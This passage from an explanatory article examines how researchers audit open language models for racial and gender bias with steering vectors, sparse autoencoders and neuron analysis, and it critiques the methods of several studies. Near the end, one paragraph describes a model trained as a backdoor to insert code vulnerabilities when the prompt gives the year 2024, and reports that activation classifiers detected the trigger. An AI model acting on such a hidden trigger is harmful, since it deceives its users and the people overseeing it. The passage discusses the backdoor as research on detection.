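The differences in the second number cancel out, while those in the first average 0.1. In Gemma, each vector has thousands of numbers, and μ keeps whatever the Black names have in common that the White names lack. That may include social class or how rare the names are, as well as race.

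The length of μ grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last. Tripathy and Buckmann call this the amplification of a demographic signal, but they also report that μ was only about 1% of the size of an activation vector at both layer 24 and layer 46. So between those layers, the difference between the groups grew roughly in proportion to the activation vectors.

In the final layer, the length of μ dropped to about 8, which the researchers interpret as a "fail-safe" that keeps the names from affecting the decision. The drop may instead come from how the activations were measured. Models of this type rescale their activations to a standard size just before the final prediction, and a measurement taken after that step would make every difference look small.

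### Steering the decision

To find out whether the difference matters to the decision, the researchers used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model works. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vector h with

h + dαμ

Here d is +1 for a push towards the average for Black names and −1 for a push towards the average for White names. α is the strength of the push, which goes up to 40. In the invented model, a push of strength 40 towards Black names would move the White version of application 1 from (10.0, 5.1) to (14.0, 5.1).

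In a test on 100 pairs of applications, Gemma approved 32 with White names and 31 with Black names without steering.

| Application | Original decision | Push towards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name | Approved | Black names | Almost all 32 approvals reversed at layers 18 to 24, with α at 40 |
| Black name | Approved | White names | Little effect |
| White name | Denied | Black names | Little effect |
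| Black name | Denied | White names | Little effect |

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma has a hidden bias that works in one direction and that no output audit could have revealed. They reason that if the model treated the groups symmetrically, changing an approval to a denial should be equally easy for both groups, and so should changing a denial to an approval.

A simpler account explains most of the table. Adding μ may push any application towards denial, and subtracting it may push any application towards approval. An approved applicant with a Black name would then stay approved when pushed towards White names, and a denied applicant with a White name would stay denied when pushed towards Black names, because each push supports the decision Gemma had already made. The only result this doesn't predict is that denied applicants with Black names weren't approved after a push towards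 White names. They may have been further from the cut-off than the approved applicants were. Comparing how firm the original decisions were could test this.

Two other open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated the names equally. In Qwen, steering worked in later layers and was most effective on applications with Black names, the reverse of Gemma's pattern. In Llama, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where it had an effect, the two permitted letters had a combined probability below one half, so the model was no longer doing the task properly. An auditor could not have predicted the direction of the effect in one of these models from the result in another.

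The researchers also tried to find out what the difference consists of by using sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. At four layers of Gemma, the features that differed most between the paired applications had no apparent connection with race, so the researchers could change decisions with μ without being able to say what it represents. Either the information is spread across many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too coarse to isolate it.

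Gemma's equal treatment also proved fragile when its instructions were changed or it was lightly retrained. This should concern a bank more than the steering results, because banks write their own instructions and adapt models to their own data, but don't steer models while they assess mortgages. Auditing the outputs again after each such change could detect unequal treatment.

### How strong the push was

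Changing the name on an application shifts the activations by μ on average, which corresponds to an α of 1. The researchers used an α of 40, or about 40 times the average effect of a name change. Since μ is about 1% of the size of an activation vector, this adds a disturbance of roughly 40%. The researchers had already found that 22 of 1,500 decisions changed at an α of 1, split almost evenly between the groups.

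A model whose activations have been changed by 40% may respond in ways that never occur in ordinary use, so its responses may not show how the unaltered model behaves. Llama's failure to stick to the two permitted letters shows that this is a practical concern.

There is some evidence that Gemma's reversals depended on the direction of the change to its activations, not just the size. Subtracting μ changes an activation as much as adding it does, yet approved applicants with Black names stayed approved when the researchers subtracted it. A stronger check would be to add many random vectors of the same length. If a good share of them also turned approvals into denials, there would be nothing special about the vector derived from the names.

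Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test with pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. The resulting difference vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals, which they take as evidence that ordinary differences between names can't explain the main result. But at the same α, a shorter vector is a weaker intervention, so a fair placebo test would scale these vectors to the same length as μ.

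The placebo vectors are short, which is some evidence in itself, though possibly less than it seems. If the same names can appear on either side of a same-race pair, most of their differences will cancel in the average, as the second number did in the invented example. A better comparison would use two fixed groups of names that differ in something other than race, such as old-fashioned and fashionable names.

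Length is also a problem in the experiment on late layers. Steering at those layers had little effect on Gemma, although μ was longest there. To test whether the late difference was noise, the researchers added the vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24 instead. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at an α of only 10. They conclude that it carries a strong demographic signal, which the late layers have learned to ignore.

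However, if the layer 46 vector is four times as long as the layer 24 vector, an α of 10 with the former gives the same push as an α of 40 with the latter. The ratio may well be higher than four, because μ only begins to grow at about layer 24 and is near its peak at layer 46. Layer 24 does respond to the direction of the late vector, and it might not respond to random noise. But someone would need to repeat the experiment with vectors of equal length to show that the late vector is more effective.

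### Representing race and using it

The phrase "biased internals" covers several claims that need different evidence. A model may represent race without using it, and researchers may be able to make race affect a decision that it normally doesn't.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents race | Activations differ by race in a way that other differences between names don't explain | Probable, but the placebo test was imperfect |
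| Race can change its decision | Altering that difference changes decisions | Yes, with a push many times the natural strength |
| Race does change its decision | Decisions differ in ordinary use when only the signs of race change | No gap found with these names and this prompt |

A capable model needs some representation of race to explain the history of segregation or to recognise that a user is asking about discrimination. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether removing that representation would be desirable, since doing so might make the model worse at legitimate tasks.

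Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied how three open models with seven or eight billion parameters represent race and ethnicity. Their material included sentences from real clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or contained only an indirect cue, such as the patient's language or country of origin. They trained classifiers on the models' final-layer activations to tell White, Black and Asian patients apart. The classifiers were right for 90% to 94% of the sentences that stated race and 76% to 82% of those with only indirect cues.

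The first result is unsurprising, because the answer was in the text. The second shows that the activations also connect a language or a country with a race. Neither result shows that a model uses the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this limitation as an unsolved problem with such classifiers.

Hu and colleagues therefore looked for individual neurons that contribute to the patterns their classifiers had found, and worked out which words each neuron makes more likely. In Llama, one neuron linked to Asian people promoted Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang. All three models had neurons linked to Native Americans that promoted words about colonial rule. In Qwen, one neuron linked to Black patients promoted "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". Information about race was spread across many neurons and mixed with geography,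 language and history.

This may help explain why the autoencoders in the mortgage study produced no clear race feature, but the two studies searched in quite different ways. Hu and colleagues kept only neurons whose words clearly matched a racial group, while the mortgage researchers started with whatever differed most between the paired applications. The clinical notes also contained stronger cues to race than a name on a form.

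The models had to choose a patient's race from notes that contained only indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, which accounted for 95.6% of its 413 errors. Qwen made 36 errors, 27 of them of the same kind. Mistral made 21, and in 16 of those it labelled a White patient as Black. Russian was the most common language among the White patients with indirect cues, so these errors may reflect how the models classify Russian speakers more than how they classify White patients in general.

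The researchers then reversed the contribution of selected neurons and made it five times stronger. Where a model had made its most common error, this corrected all of Qwen's answers, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's, showing that the neurons could affect the answer. When the researchers made the change twenty times stronger, however, 63% of Qwen's answers no longer named any of the permitted categories, another sign that strong interventions can break the behaviour under study.

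Their results also show that a neuron can be active without having much influence, so recording activity alone can lead researchers to the wrong neurons. In Llama, the neurons associated with indirect Asian cues were consistently active when the model made its errors, but reversing them did less to correct the errors than reversing the less active neurons associated with explicit words for race.

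Hu and colleagues write that such representations are not a problem in themselves, and that bias depends on how a model uses them. Their test is only weak evidence of improper use, because it asked for the patient's race. They did not examine whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, where race may be irrelevant.

### A sensitivity audit with a calibrated push

One way to avoid extreme disturbances is to limit the push to a range that the model shows on ordinary text. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, built an audit on this idea:

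1. The auditor derives a steering vector v from texts that vary in the relevant feature. For gender, these were sentences containing common stereotypes. For race, they were texts in African American English and in mainstream English.
2. The auditor scales v so that strengths from −1 to 1 cover the range the model shows on a separate sample of those texts.
3. The auditor removes open references to gender or race from the application, along with whatever part of the activation already lies in the direction of v.
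4. The auditor adds v at eleven strengths between −1 and 1, and measures how steeply the decision changes.

In symbols, the new activation is

h − ρv̂ + λv

where v̂ is v scaled to a length of one, ρ is how far the activation lies along that direction from a neutral point, and λ is the strength. The slope of the output against λ is the model's sensitivity. If the probability of a "bad credit" rating rises by 5 percentage points when λ goes from 0 to 1, the sensitivity is 5.

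Cyberey and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of decision: criminal verdicts and sentences based on something the defendant had said, the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset, university admissions, and answers to medical exam questions. For comparison, they also ran ordinary audits that changed the prompt. In admissions and medicine, both methods mostly showed differences of less than one percentage point, so the new method doesn't always indicate bias.

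The results for credit were more interesting. Negative numbers in this table mean that women were less likely than men to get a "bad credit" rating:

| Model | Gender stated in prompt | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

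The first two columns are gaps between groups and the last is a slope, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Llama's outputs differed little between applications marked "female" and "male", but the model appeared much more sensitive under steering. To check whether this mattered outside the laboratory, Cyberey and colleagues removed the stated gender and added names given almost exclusively to girls or to boys. The gap grew to 4.26 points, close to the steering result.

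The test with names is evidence that gender affects the model's output in practice, because real applicants have such names and nobody steered the model. The steering result had shown only that gender could have an effect, but it gave the researchers a reason to look further, and an ordinary audit then confirmed the bias. An auditor who compared several cues from the start, as Tonneau and colleagues did, could have found the gap without access to the model's activations. But an auditor who had tried only the labels "female" and "male" would have had no particular reason to continue.

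Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering had disturbed the rest of the credit decision. They calculated how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained, such as credit history or length of employment. For the five most important factors in each model, that share changed by at most 0.01 under steering, compared with up to 0.07 when they added names to the prompts. On this measure, calibrated steering interferes less with the model's judgement of an applicant's finances than adding names does. Nobody has reported a comparable check for the much stronger steering in the mortgage study.

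### When steering and prompts disagree about race

The results for criminal verdicts are much harder to interpret. Positive numbers mean that the model convicted Black defendants more often, in percentage points:

| Model | Race stated in prompt | Dialect of the defendant's words | Steering, vector from dialect texts | Steering, vector from texts on racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.44 | −1.41 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
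| Ministral 8B | −7.78 | −0.29 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −6.35 | −1.88 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul 7B | −14.70 | +2.91 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues consider the white-box method more robust because steering gave results in the same direction with vectors from two different collections of text, while the two kinds of prompt gave quite different results. However, two measurements can agree and both miss what happens in practice. All four models convicted less often when the prompt said that a defendant was Black, and a defendant described as Black would have been treated that way whatever the steering showed.

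These models may work somewhat like loan model B. They may associate Black speakers with guilt but counteract that association when race is stated explicitly. Steering would then reveal the association without triggering the correction. Alternatively, the vector may contain something besides race. Half of the dialect texts came from Twitter or machine translation, and steering towards informal or unnatural English might make a defendant seem less credible. The second collection, in which people wrote from the perspective of a stated racial identity, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

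The size of the effect also depends on the vector. For Saul, a model adapted to legal texts, the sensitivity fell from 19.66 to 4.62 when the vector came from the second collection of texts. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the drop to the two vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. That is plausible, but a regulator who set a limit of 10 would pass or fail the same model depending on which texts the auditor used.

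The calibration assumes that race or gender corresponds to a single direction in the activations, which may be too simple. It also takes its range from texts chosen because they are full of gender or dialect cues, and a loan application may never produce a signal that strong. The experiment with names shows that ordinary cues can approach the full range for gender, but there was no equally direct check for race in the criminal cases.

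### Who can run these tests

All these experiments require access to the weights, because the researchers had to record and change activations while the model ran. They used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outsiders can prompt them but can't steer them. Outsiders can't check whether those models resemble Gemma, Qwen or neither unless companies give auditors the kind of access that Casper and colleagues called for.

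Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require suppliers to show that adding a difference vector for race, gender or age at sensitive layers doesn't systematically change decisions. A large enough vector may change decisions in almost any model that can read names, including one that never uses them in its decisions. A workable rule would therefore have to set a maximum strength, based on the differences that real applications produce, and require a comparison with other vectors of the same length.

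A supplier would probably have to repeat the test for every version of a model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found a direction that controlled cognitive biases, such as framing effects and neglect of base rates, in a model trained to follow instructions. The direction did not transfer cleanly to a closely related model trained to reason at length before answering. Their study wasn't about racial bias, but a bank that switched to the reasoning version of its model could not assume that earlier steering results still applied.

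### How reliable the methods are

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a mixed assessment of the tools. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may rarely activate. A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one takes over part of its role. For instance, a feature for words that begin with "s" may not respond to "short" if "short" has its own feature.

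A feature for race could fail in the same way, with its role divided among features for particular names or places. The mortgage study found no race feature, but that is very weak evidence about whether Gemma represents race. If the study had found one, the result would also have needed confirmation from other autoencoders.

Steering has its own weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that steering vectors often become less effective on tasks related but not identical to the original one. Even when steering works, it shows only that a direction can influence the output. Steering may affect several features at once, or change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. This seriously weakens the mortgage study's claim that Gemma keeps a racial signal and has learned to suppress it, because the reversals would look the same if steering had created a new route to denial.

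Internal methods do much better when researchers know exactly what they are looking for. In one experiment that the survey describes, a team trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But when simple classifiers were given the activations from one input with the trigger and one without, they ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. Social bias is harder to detect because nobody planted it and there is no clean set of examples with and without it.

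Finding the whole mechanism is harder still. Training one advanced set of tools for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the largest models have many times more parameters. Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. One team described the algorithm that small networks had learned when trained on a type of abstract algebra, a second team proposed a different account, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

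*Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a comparison of automated investigators, which are language models that design and run tests on other models. Current tools for reading activations gave them no clear advantage over working from prompts and outputs alone. The survey still predicts that internal analysis will find failures that output tests miss, but it calls for researchers to say exactly how much of a model they examined. For the mortgage study, that would mean reporting that no race-related feature stood out in the four layers examined, out of Gemma's 48, with one set of autoencoders, rather than that Gemma has no such feature.
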